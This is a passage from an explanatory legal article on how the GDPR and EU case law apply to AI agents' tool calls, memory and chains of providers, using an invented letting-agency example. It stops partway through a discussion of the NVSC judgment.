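# AI agents and the GDPR: which actions trigger data protection duties, and how the case law on automated processing applies

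## What an AI agent does and what the GDPR regulates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied since May 2018 and places duties on nearly every organisation that handles information about people. An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal using tools such as a mailbox search or a database query. The GDPR becomes relevant as soon as an agent opens an inbox, because emails contain information about people.

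The GDPR does not mention AI agents. The AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, does not define "agent" either (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). The GDPR can still apply to agents, because its duties depend on what somebody does with personal data and why, whatever technology they use. Applying it to an agent therefore requires looking at each of the agent's actions separately.

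### The agent loop

In an invented example, a letting agency in an EU country has one flat to let and 60 applications for it. The agency uses an AI agent to handle them, which makes it the deployer, meaning the organisation or person that gives an agent a task. A US company hosts the language model and is therefore its provider. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What it does for the agency | Whose data may turn up |
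|---|---|---|
| Search mailbox | Finds applications and their attachments | Applicants, their partners, employers and referees, and anyone else who has written to the agency |
| Query tenant database | Shows whether an applicant has rented through the agency before | Current and former tenants |
| Fetch credit score | Sends an applicant's details to a credit agency and brings back a number | The applicant |
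| Write memory | Saves a note for later | Anyone whom the note mentions |
| Send email | Writes to applicants or referees | The recipient and anyone whom the text mentions |

An employee gives the agent the goal of drawing up a shortlist and writing to everyone who applied. The model then produces a plan, which is text that splits the goal into smaller tasks. For the first task, it produces a tool call, a request that names one tool and its inputs, such as a mailbox search for the flat's address. Ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, runs the search and adds the result, perhaps a dozen emails, to the text the model receives next. The agent may save a note. The model then receives the goal, the plan and the results so far, and produces the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or a limit stops it.

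One instruction can therefore set off many operations. If the agent runs one mailbox search, one database query and one credit check and sends one email for each applicant, the employee's instruction leads to 240 tool calls, not counting any notes. Because the model runs on the US company's systems, each turn of the loop also sends that company whatever the agent has placed in the model's input.

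A chatbot that only answers questions has one output, which the person who asked sees. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, describes language models as reactive to the user, whereas agents can make tool calls in the background and start operations on their own. It treats calls to internet services as "de facto partial outputs", which go to the outside world, may contain personal data, and can go unnoticed by both the user and the organisation in charge. Nannini and colleagues also consider the use of outside tools the critical difference between an agent and a language model without them. They add that an agent changes things beyond the conversation, for example by sending an email or altering a database record.

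The line between chatbots and AI agents is not sharp. Many products called chatbots now search the web and remember earlier conversations, and the AEPD describes the technology as a grayscale. For data protection, the tools a product can access matter far more than its label.

A language model has no memory of its own, so developers have to add it as a separate component. Working memory holds what the agent needs during a task, and long-term memory holds what it keeps between tasks. When an agent seems to have learned that a certain landlord dislikes short leases, it has usually stored that as a note. The AEPD warns against confusing this with retraining the model, which in many cases never happens. The distinction matters in practice because a note is far easier to find and delete than information in a trained model.

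The same deployment can also handle different data on each run. Suppose the agency gives the agent the same goal on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the credit agency's service responds and the agent moves on. On Tuesday the service is slow and the call fails, so the model searches the mailbox for evidence of income instead. Among the payslips it finds an email in which an applicant attributes a gap in earnings to chemotherapy, so the agent takes in health data, which it did not do on Monday.

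The AEPD describes this mechanism in general terms, saying that a different token (a fragment of text that the model produces) or a delay in one call can change the entire plan. It attributes the problem to implementations that lack control over sources, software versions, memory and accessible services, rather than to agents themselves. That seems right but incomplete, because a deployer that removed all the variation would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. Errors add to the effect. For example, if a badly worded database query returns half a tenant's record and the model treats it as complete, every later step builds on that mistake.

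One clean test run is therefore poor evidence of what data an agent will handle. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to list in full what the agent does to the outside world, where the data travel, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. A deployer needs the same list, and the table above is a rough start. It describes what the agent *can* reach, which is safer than recording what it reached in a test.

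The letting agency can choose how much of this a person sees. The AEPD describes four arrangements: the agent proposes and a person acts, the two collaborate, the agent acts after consulting a person or getting approval, or the agent acts while a person watches. The agency could use any of them, and could choose a stricter one for sending emails than for searching the mailbox.

### The GDPR's basic terms

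Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if it doesn't include a name. The Council of the EU's working paper on reforming the law, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), restates the existing test for "identifiable", under which one must consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, directly or indirectly. If the agent's notes refer only to "applicant 14", they still contain personal data as long as the agency can match the number to an application.

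A data subject is a person whom the data are about. In the example, the data subjects include all 60 applicants, the former landlord who wrote a reference, and the partner whose salary appears on a joint bank statement. These people are non-users, meaning that they do not operate the agent, and they may not know it exists.

Processing means any operation on personal data, including reading, storing, sending and deleting, so most of the agent's tool calls are likely to qualify. The GDPR divides responsibility between two main roles. A controller decides why and how to process personal data and bears the main duties. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions, as a payroll firm does for a shop. Only a person or organisation can hold either role, so the agent cannot. The AEPD classes agents as "means", like any other system an organisation uses to process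 personal data.

The AEPD gives the example of a business trip. An agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks exchange rates and transport, buys the tickets and forwards the itinerary. An office assistant or outside travel agency used to do this with the same data and services. The AEPD recommends that an organisation first work out the data protection analysis as if a person or a firm were performing the operations, and only then add what is specific to the agent. This is good advice for the letting agency too, since checking references was processing long before software did it. But the second step will often be the larger one. If a credit check failed, a human assistant would probably try again later and would be unlikely to search years of correspondence, as an agent might. In the regulator's view, organisations that add an agent to an existing activity need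 to review their compliance afresh, because the agent can change the context, scope and risks of the processing and can even add purposes.

Article 5 of the GDPR lays down the principles that govern all processing:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal ground, must treat people fairly and must be open about what it does.
- Purpose limitation: data that an organisation collected for a stated purpose may not serve an incompatible one.
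- Data minimisation: the organisation may process only the data necessary for the purpose.
- Accuracy: data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation: the organisation may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: the organisation must protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
- Accountability: the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with all of this.

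Every processing operation also needs at least one of the six lawful bases in Article 6, which are consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. Article 9 forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. The email about chemotherapy falls under this rule, even though the agent came across it by accident.

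Independent national regulators called supervisory authorities, such as the AEPD in Spain and the DPC in Ireland, enforce the GDPR. They can investigate, order changes and impose fines. They agree on common guidance in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

### How much weight each source carries

Statutes, judgments, regulators' papers and commentary all bear on questions about AI agents, but they differ widely in legal force. The text of the GDPR ranks highest and applies directly in every member state. Its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, help with interpretation but create no duties of their own.

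The judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rank next. National judges ask it what a provision means, and its interpretation binds national courts, but the national judges decide the dispute themselves. National judgments rank lower. A German ruling on the GDPR may persuade a Spanish judge but does not bind one.

Decisions of supervisory authorities bind the organisations they are addressed to, unless a court overturns them. Guidance from the EDPB or a national regulator does not bind courts or companies, although the EDPB can also issue binding decisions when national regulators disagree about a case. Guidance is still the best available indication of how the body that issued it will act in an investigation, so a company that ignores it should have a reason. Drafts and legislative proposals have no legal force.

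The AEPD's paper of February 2026 is guidance and is not binding, in Spain or elsewhere. The 71-page document is written for controllers and processors that are considering using agents. It describes the technology, its weak points, the compliance questions and the threats, and ends with a long list of safeguards. It does not cover agents in the domestic sphere, the development of language models, or agents that handle no personal data, and it does not assess whether any particular use is lawful. It is useful because it discusses matters such as memory and tool calls in detail, while the GDPR's own wording is general. Other official guidance was scarce at the time. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office, the European Commission body responsible for much of the AI Act, had published nothing specifically on agents as of early 2026.

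The best-known judgments on automated processing concern older systems. *Google Spain* (C-131/12), from 2014, was about a search engine and arose under the directive that preceded the GDPR. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), from 2023, was about a credit agency's scores. Neither system planned its own steps towards a goal. It is unconfirmed whether any court has yet ruled on an AI agent under the GDPR. Decisions are scattered across the courts of the member states and many are unpublished, so a lower court's ruling could easily have gone unnoticed. The older judgments are binding on what the GDPR's words mean, but someone still has to argue that the letting agency's facts are close enough for those judgments to apply.

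The GDPR itself may also change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and to let companies rely on legitimate interests, subject to conditions, to train or operate AI systems (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). They kept the present definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and backed an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, with added safeguards (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy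 concerns*, 2026). In Parliament, lawmakers presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026). By October, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate a common text only after that, so for now the proposal changes none of the letting agency's duties.

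## When a tool call is processing of personal data

When the letting agency's agent looks up the floor area of the empty flat, the GDPR has no bearing on the lookup. When it looks up an applicant, the GDPR applies. A tool call falls under the regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. The call involves information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (Article 4(1)).
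2. Somebody performs an operation on that information, such as retrieving, using or sending it (Article 4(2)).
3. No exclusion in Article 2 applies. The GDPR leaves out criminal investigations by the police, for example, and the purely personal activities of private individuals.
4. The processing has one of the links to the EU that Article 3 requires.

The GDPR covers manual processing only where it involves organised files. This limit never exempts an agent's tool calls, because software carries them all out.

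Several of the leading judgments interpret the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but they remain relevant because the definition of personal data hardly changed. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, notes that the Court of Justice treats the definitions in the directive, the GDPR and the parallel regulation for EU institutions as essentially identical.

### Information that relates to a person

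In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held on him, and the institute refused to hand over his exam script. The words "any information" in the definition of personal data include opinions and assessments, and information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner.

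If a letting agency's AI agent saves the note "polite, but vague about income" about an applicant, it is personal data about that applicant. A record of water damage in a kitchen is mainly about the kitchen, but it also relates to the former tenant if the agency consults it to decide whether to accept that tenant again.

In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025), the Court ruled that an opinion is so closely tied to the person who holds it that a regulator need not also examine its purpose and effect. An applicant's email complaining about a previous landlord is therefore personal data about the applicant. It is also personal data about the landlord if he is a living person whom the agency can identify.

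Inferences also count as personal data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian credit agency CRIF (C-487/21), the Court said that personal data include information that results from processing, such as an assessment of someone's ability to pay. If an agent reads a payslip with a gap in it and writes "probably ill last year", the agency using the agent now holds a new piece of personal data, even though nobody told it this and the inference may be wrong.

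Statements that the model invents about a person are a slightly harder case, but they are probably personal data too. Suppose the model summarises a reference and adds two missed rent payments that the letter never mentions. The false claim can still be personal data, because the definition does not require information to be true. The EU's data protection regulators said this in a 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data, and the GDPR's principle of accuracy presupposes that personal data can be wrong. The invented payments could also lose the applicant the flat, which is the kind of effect that matters under *Nowak*.

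No judgment of the Court of Justice on invented output is known. The issue has reached regulators, however. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man about whom ChatGPT had produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children, mixed with correct details such as his home town. A wholly fictional person is different. If the model makes up an applicant who matches nobody, there is no data subject. (Whether a model's weights themselves hold personal data is a separate dispute, which matters for storage.)

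### Who can identify the person

Names are easy to classify as personal data. The judgments on identifiability mostly concern codes and numbers, so they matter for any deployer that hopes to avoid the GDPR by removing names before the agent calls a tool.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued to stop federal websites from keeping records of his visits. The records contained his dynamic IP address, a number that his internet provider changed with each new connection. The website operator could not identify him from the address alone, but the provider could. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) held that such an address is personal data for the website operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help. SCL's *Breyer*, a commentary from the Society for Computers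 and Law, explains that these means are the legal channels the operator could use to get the information after a cyberattack. Under the same judgment, a person is not identifiable if the law prohibits the identification, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

That limit may shrink as agents improve. The test takes account of available technology, and an agent with web search can compare a few details against hundreds of pages for very little money. Information that was anonymous to a clerk in 2016 may therefore be identifiable to a company with an agent in 2026. No court is known to have said this about agents, but it follows from the test.

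Under *IAB Europe* (C-604/22), decided in 2024, data can be personal even if its holder needs outside help to identify the person. IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, set the rules for a string of characters that records which uses of their data website visitors have accepted. The association could not link a string to a person by itself, but the Court held that the string was personal data if someone could link it by reasonable means to an identifier such as an IP address. The Court also noted that the association's members had to give it identifying information on request. A tool company that receives "applicant 14" and has a contractual right to ask the agency who that is would be in a similar position.

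Removing a person's name may not make data anonymous, even if nobody has a key linking the data back to them. On the same day in 2024 the Court decided *OC v Commission* (C-479/22 P), about a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office. The release did not name the researcher it accused, but it gave her sex, nationality, father's occupation and grant size, among other details, which together made her identifiable. An agent that replaces a name with a code but leaves in "paediatric nurse, moving from Graz with twins" can leave the person identifiable in the same way.

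### When coded data go to somebody else

*EDPS v SRB* is the most important judgment for an agent that strips names. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the regulator for EU institutions. In 2017 the SRB placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under resolution, which replaces ordinary insolvency. It later asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had assessed whether shareholders and creditors would have fared better in ordinary insolvency. Each comment had a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could match to a name. Five complaints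 followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that coding can, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and that the data are then not personal for that recipient. It rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal data, for everybody, as long as a key exists somewhere. But the SRB lost on the point that had started the dispute, its duty to inform people. That duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, and at that moment it could identify who had written them, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could do so later. The Court did not decide whether the comments were in fact personal data for Deloitte.

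Suppose the letting agency gives its agent a sixth tool, an affordability calculator that an outside company runs. Before each call, software on the agency's own computers replaces the applicant's name with a code. The calculator receives "applicant 14, net income 2,900 euros, rent 1,100 euros" and returns "affordable".

Nothing changes for the agency. Because it holds the key, both the income figure it sends and the verdict it gets back are personal data. The law firm Garrigues also reads the judgment to mean that anyone who can reverse the code must comply fully with data protection law, starting with having a legal basis.

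The answer may be different for the calculator company. Chiara derives four requirements from the judgment. The sender must have taken measures that really prevent the data from being attributed to a person. The recipient must be unable to undo those measures, must be unable to identify people by other means, and must not make the data available to others who could. A company that only does arithmetic might meet all four, but one that also sells credit reports might not, because it could match the income and the rent against its own files. Stalla-Bourdillon concludes that whoever claims that data are anonymous seems to have the burden of showing that re-identification can reasonably be ruled out, so the company could not rely solely on the name being missing.

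Three things make the judgment less useful to deployers than it looks.

The comments sent to Deloitte were unusually well protected. The SRB staff who handled them had no access to the identity documents, the SRB filtered and merged the comments before sending them, and a small team at Deloitte opened them on a dedicated server. An agent that deletes names from free text and sends the rest to whatever tool it picks offers much weaker protection.

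If the language model itself removes the names, the calculator company does not receive them, but the model's provider already has. To keep the names from the provider too, the agency would have to remove them with its software before any text reaches the model.

The calculator company may also be working on the agency's instructions as its processor. The EDPS argued that a processor's position cannot be separated from the controller's, but the Court did not examine this argument because it could decide the appeal without it. Stalla-Bourdillon points to guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, which is not binding in the EU. Under that guidance, the recipient's own perspective counts only if the recipient is neither a processor nor a joint controller. Many tool companies are likely to be processors, so a deployer that treats coded data as anonymous in their hands takes a legal risk while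 the question remains open.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for public comment until 30 October 2026, may eventually narrow it. Until there is a final version, the cautious course is to treat coded data as personal data at both ends of the call.

### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission wanted to write a version of this reasoning into the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanation that information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. If that organisation passed the information to someone who has such means, it would become personal data only for the recipient.

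That last part goes beyond *EDPS v SRB*. The Court said that if third parties may well be able to identify someone, that person is identifiable both for the transfer and for any later processing by those third parties. If the calculator company cannot identify applicant 14 but forwards the figures to a data broker that can, the forwarding is processing of personal data under the judgment, but under the Commission's explanation the company would be outside the GDPR when it sent them.

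EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, objects that the same dataset could count as personal for one company in a chain but not for the next, and that organisations would have to keep reclassifying their data. This criticism is fair for agents, whose chains of tools can change with every run. But it is partly a criticism of the Court, because *EDPS v SRB* already allows the classification to differ between sender and recipient. EDRi replies that the Court ruled on one narrow set of facts, and that legislators should not turn its reasoning into a general rule.

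The member states rejected the Commission's change to the definition of personal data. The Council presidency's text of February 2026 deleted the change and proposed instead that the EDPB issue guidelines on when coded data may stop being personal for certain organisations. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Austria welcomed the decision to keep the definition, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing an updated one. White reports that the October position that kept the definition also adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, the legal term for replacing names with codes. The EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed the Commission's wording. The change could still return in the negotiations with Parliament.

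### Reading without keeping

Most of the people whose data an agent reads are usually irrelevant to its task. An email search for a flat's address, for example, might return a dozen messages, some of which mention a partner, a boss or a sick child. A deployer might argue that it never meant to process these people's data.

In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), the Court of Justice held that putting personal data on a web page is processing by partly automatic means, because the page has to be loaded onto a server. Bodil Lindqvist, who worked for a Swedish parish, had written web pages at home about 18 colleagues, giving names, hobbies and some telephone numbers, and mentioning one colleague's injured foot. The Court rejected the idea that ordinary computer use was too trivial to count. But Lindqvist had chosen to write about these particular people, so the judgment offers little guidance on software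 that collects data indiscriminately.

In *Google Spain* (C-131/12), Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop showing, in searches for his name, newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property for unpaid social security debts. Google argued that its search engine handled all the information on the web without picking out personal data. The Court held that collecting, indexing, storing and displaying the pages was processing, regardless of whether Google distinguished personal data from the rest. This was so even though the newspaper had already published the notices and Google had not altered them.

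The same reasoning applies to the mailbox search. The agent retrieves the emails and the model receives their text, which is processing of personal data even if the deployer has no interest in the sick child. Retrieving personal data from public web pages is processing too.

An agent that opens a page containing personal data, uses one fact from it and discards the rest has almost certainly processed personal data. The comparison with Google is less exact here because Google kept an index, but Article 4(2) lists retrieval, consultation and use separately from storage, so any one of them is enough. In 2023 the Court held that a Czech mobile app processed personal data when it read the QR code on a Covid certificate and showed the holder's details to the person checking it (C-659/22). The GDPR also has no equivalent of the copyright exception for certain temporary copies made by a computer.

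Discarding the data makes it much easier to comply with the rules on storage and data minimisation, but those rules matter only once the GDPR applies. The claim that an agent "keeps nothing" is also often untrue, since the text may remain in a log or on the model provider's servers.

Opening a page that contains no personal data is not processing under the GDPR, but the deployer rarely knows beforehand whether a page contains any. For tools such as mailbox search or web browsing, it makes more sense to assume that the GDPR applies than to examine the results of each call.

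### Private users and the companies that supply them

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual's purely personal or household activity. If one of the 60 applicants uses her own agent to read her inbox, find flats and draft replies, she is probably exempt. Recital 18 lists correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples of such activity, provided they have no connection to a professional or commercial activity.

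*Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014) is the leading judgment. František Ryneš fixed a camera under the roof of his house in the Czech Republic after vandals had attacked it several times. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The Court interpreted the exemption narrowly and held that his activity was not "purely" personal, because the camera covered a public space and so pointed outwards from his private sphere. It also accepted that letters and address books are exempt even if they happen to concern other people's private lives, which fits an agent that sorts its user's own mail.

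The household exemption is narrower than many users would expect. It does not apply if the applicant's agent publishes a list of bad landlords with their names, because in *Lindqvist* the Court refused the exemption for pages that an indefinite number of people could read. Nor does it cover a private landlord who uses an agent to choose a tenant for his one flat, since he is engaged in a commercial activity. It is less clear whether the exemption covers someone who has an agent compile everything the web contains about a new neighbour out of private curiosity, and the Court has not decided such a case. Recital 18 exempts some online activity, but systematic research on a stranger looks rather like pointing a camera at the house opposite.

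A customer's exemption for personal or household activities does not cover the company behind the agent. According to recital 18, the GDPR applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for processing personal data for such activities. When a user's agent sends her friends' emails to a provider's servers, she may have no duties under the GDPR while the provider has many. The provider's duties depend on whether it is a controller or a processor.

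### The link to the EU

The letting agency's office is in an EU country, so under Article 3(1) the GDPR covers all processing in the context of that office's activities, wherever the computers are. This holds even though the model runs in the United States, and even if an applicant is a Canadian writing from Toronto.

A foreign company can also come under Article 3(1) through a local branch. In *Google Spain*, the US company ran the search engine and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The Court considered these activities inseparable because the advertising paid for the search engine. A US agent provider with a sales office in Dublin could face the same argument.

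A company with no establishment in the EU comes under Article 3(2) if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour there. This test covers users more clearly than non-users. If a US start-up with no European office sells a mailbox agent to a customer in Madrid, it offers her a service, so her data are covered. The start-up has offered nothing to the friend who emailed her, and Article 3(2) refers to offering services "to such data subjects", meaning the people whose data the company processes. On a literal reading, the friend's data fall outside unless the agent's work amounts to monitoring his behaviour. A court might well prefer a broader reading, because otherwise only one side of an email conversation would be protected.

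### Ten tool calls by the letting agency

The agency acts commercially and has its office in the EU, so neither the household exemption nor the territorial limits in Article 3 exclude its calls from the GDPR. Whether the GDPR covers a given call therefore depends on whether the call involves an operation on information about an identifiable person.

| Tool call | Processing of personal data? | Reason |
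|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the flat's address | Yes | The call retrieves applicants' emails, including what they contain about partners, employers and referees. |
| Query the tenant database for an applicant's name and find no match | Yes | The query uses the name, and "has not rented here before" is information about the applicant. |
| Query the tenant database for the number of tenancies that ended last year | Yes | The software counts individual tenants' records. The total itself is not personal data, so the agent can pass it on freely. |
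| Query the tenant database for the empty flat's floor area | No | The information is about a flat. This would change if the agency used it to assess a person, such as the owner. |
| Fetch an applicant's credit score | Yes | The call sends identifying details to the credit agency and brings back an assessment of the applicant. |
| Check whether the credit agency's service is running | No | The request contains only technical information, unless it includes an employee's personal login. |
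| Write the note "applicant 14: income gap, probably illness" | Yes | The agency can match the number to a name, and a guess about a person is personal data even if it is wrong. |
| Write the note "credit service slow before 9 a.m." | No | The note concerns a computer system. |
| Send an email rejecting an applicant | Yes | The agent uses the applicant's address and communicates a decision about that person. |
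| Email a property company's general address to ask about parking | No | A company is not a living person. Naming an employee on either side would change the answer. |

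## Who is responsible for what an agent does

An AI agent is a means of processing data, not a legal person, so the people and companies involved are responsible for what it does. The AEPD treats even an agent's level of autonomy as the controller's design decision. If a letting agency allows its agent to send emails without approval, the agency has chosen how to process data and is responsible for that choice.

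Up to five parties can be involved: the deployer, the provider of the finished agent, the provider of the language model, the providers of the tools, and the person who types in the goal. For example, the letting agency might rent its agent as an online service from a software company, which pays the US company to run the model.

### The test for controllers and processors

In *NVSC* (C-683/21, 2023), the Court of Justice identified the controller by asking whether an organisation had actually influenced, for its own purposes, why and how personal data was processed (the "purposes and means" in the GDPR). An organisation can be a controller without having a formal title or giving written instructions. A contract that labels a supplier a "processor" is therefore only evidence of the supplier's role.

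The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors (07/2020) divide the means of processing into two kinds, because almost every technology company makes some decisions about how to process its customers' data. The controller must decide the essential means, such as which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may see it. A processor may choose technical details such as the software. This division is hard to apply to AI agents. A payroll firm's customer decides in advance which data the firm will use, whereas an agent selects emails and database records during the task. Its selection depends on the deployer's goal, the agent provider's standing instructions and the model.

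Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the two need a contract that sets out the subject, duration and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. The processor must follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, help with data subjects' requests, and delete or return the data at the end. It also needs the controller's permission to bring in another processor, so the software company needs the letting agency's permission to use the US company's model. A small agency can rarely negotiate its contract and will have to choose between standard terms. Under the EDPB's guidelines, weak bargaining power does not excuse agreeing to terms that breach the GDPR.

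Under Article 29, a processor may process the data only on the controller's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. The same applies to anyone who works under the authority of the controller or the processor. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If the software company used the agency's mailbox to develop a new product without permission, it would need its own lawful basis and would owe the applicants the duties of a controller.

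### How the test applies to the five parties

The letting agency is the easiest case. It is the controller because it wants a tenant, chose to use an AI agent, and connected the mailbox and the database. This is so even though it bought a standard product and does not understand how the product works.

The agent provider's role depends largely on whether it handles the data. If the agent runs entirely on the agency's own computers, the AEPD sees no need to analyse roles further. If another company supplies the agent as a service, the AEPD classes that company as a processor, like an outside travel agency that books trips for an employer. This is a reasonable starting point but a little too simple, because the provider also writes standing instructions that affect how persistently the agent searches and what it remembers, and customers can usually predict what a travel agency will do better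 than what an agent will do.

The model provider is normally a processor too, whether the deployer hires it directly or the agent provider does. Nannini and colleagues note that the agent provider and the model provider may be separate companies with separate obligations under the AI Act. The same is true under the GDPR, so each company's terms need checking. One of them might delete the agency's emails after each task while the other keeps them to retrain a model. The AEPD gives retraining as an example of use for purposes unrelated to the original controller. Such use can be lawful but needs its own justification.

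For tool providers, the AEPD's comparison with a person doing the same job leads to different answers:

- A service that supplies opening hours or share prices, and cannot link the request to a user, has no role under the GDPR.
- A service that receives no personal data in the request itself, but links requests to a user in order to remember the context, is a processor.
- A storage or translation service that receives personal data as part of the task is also a processor.
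- A car-hire firm is a separate controller when an employer's agent fetches an employee's billing details from it.
- An insurer is a separate controller when a clinic's agent sends it the costs of a patient's treatment.

The car-hire firm and the insurer differ from the translation service because they keep records for their own business. The employer cannot tell the car-hire firm to delete its accounts. An agent can also create such relationships by accident. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf, for example in exchange for access to a news site. It advises controllers to map the data flows, record each outside party's role, and not let agents give consent without some control.

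The individual user may be an employee or a private person. An employee who asks for a shortlist acts under the letting agency's authority and is not a separate controller. But an employee who uses the agent to look up a former partner's address in the tenant database becomes a controller for that search. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor as one of the threats agents bring.

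When the household exemption covers a private user, it is unsettled whether her provider is a controller or a processor. If the provider is only a processor, it must keep the data secure, but nobody has a controller's duties towards the people who write to her. Regulators therefore have a reason to look closely at anything the provider decides for itself, such as how long it keeps her emails.

### Shared responsibility

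Two or more organisations that jointly determine the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree openly on who performs which duties, in particular who informs data subjects and answers their requests. Data subjects may exercise their rights against any of them, regardless of their agreement. Judgments since 2018 have made joint control fairly easy to establish.

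*Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018) concerned a German training company with a Facebook fan page. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company statistics. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the company received only anonymised statistics, but it had asked Facebook to process the data and had set the criteria for the statistics. The Court held that the company shared responsibility with Facebook. According to the summary in the case-law database IPPT (2018), using someone else's platform did not exempt the company from its obligations. A deployer that adjusts the settings of a ready-made agent is in a similar position, and usually has more influence because it also writes the agent's goal.

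In *Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17), decided a month later, members of Finland's Jehovah's Witnesses had taken notes on people they visited, including their religious beliefs. According to the judgment (2018), the members decided for themselves whether and how to collect data, and the community said it could not see the notes. The community organised the preaching, allocated areas and kept a list of people who wanted no more visits. The Court held that a community can be a joint controller with its members if it organises, coordinates and encourages the preaching, even if it has no access to the data and gave no written instructions (ruling reproduced by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, FRA).

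Under the judgment, the members also could not rely on the exemption for personal activities, because they approached strangers and passed some of the data on to their congregations. A volunteer whose agent keeps notes on landlords for a tenants' association would probably lose the exemption for the same reasons, and the association could be a joint controller.

*Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019) limited this broad responsibility by assessing it separately for each operation. An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When a page opened, the visitor's browser sent Facebook an IP address and technical data, even if the visitor had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. The shop could not control which data the browser sent or what Facebook did with them.

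The Court held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data. The shop had added the button knowing what it did, the transmission would not have happened otherwise, and the shop gained publicity in return. The Court added that the shop's responsibility seemed even greater towards visitors without a Facebook account. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Its duties were limited in the same way, so it had to inform visitors only about the collection and transmission. The German court that referred the case had worried that a wider duty would in practice ban shops from embedding other companies' content, since they cannot explain processing they know nothing about.

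This judgment is the most useful one for an agent's chain of tools. The letting agency is responsible for reading the applications and sending them to the model. It is not responsible for the model provider's later training if it has no say in it. But if the agency accepts training in return for a lower price, it is likely to be jointly responsible for handing over the data, like the clothing shop that accepted Facebook's data collection in return for publicity. The applicants have never dealt with the model provider, so they are in much the same position as visitors to the shop's website who had no Facebook account.

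*NVSC* is about an organisation that never handled the data itself. In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the national public health centre, the NVSC, to obtain a system for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. The centre picked a company to create an app, and its staff emailed the company about the wording of the app's questions. The app went online in April, and 3,802 people entered their data. The centre had no contract with the company, never acquired the app and had not authorised its release. When the data protection regulator fined the centre 12,000 euros and the company 3,000 euros, the centre said the company was the sole controller, while the company said it was only the centre's processor.

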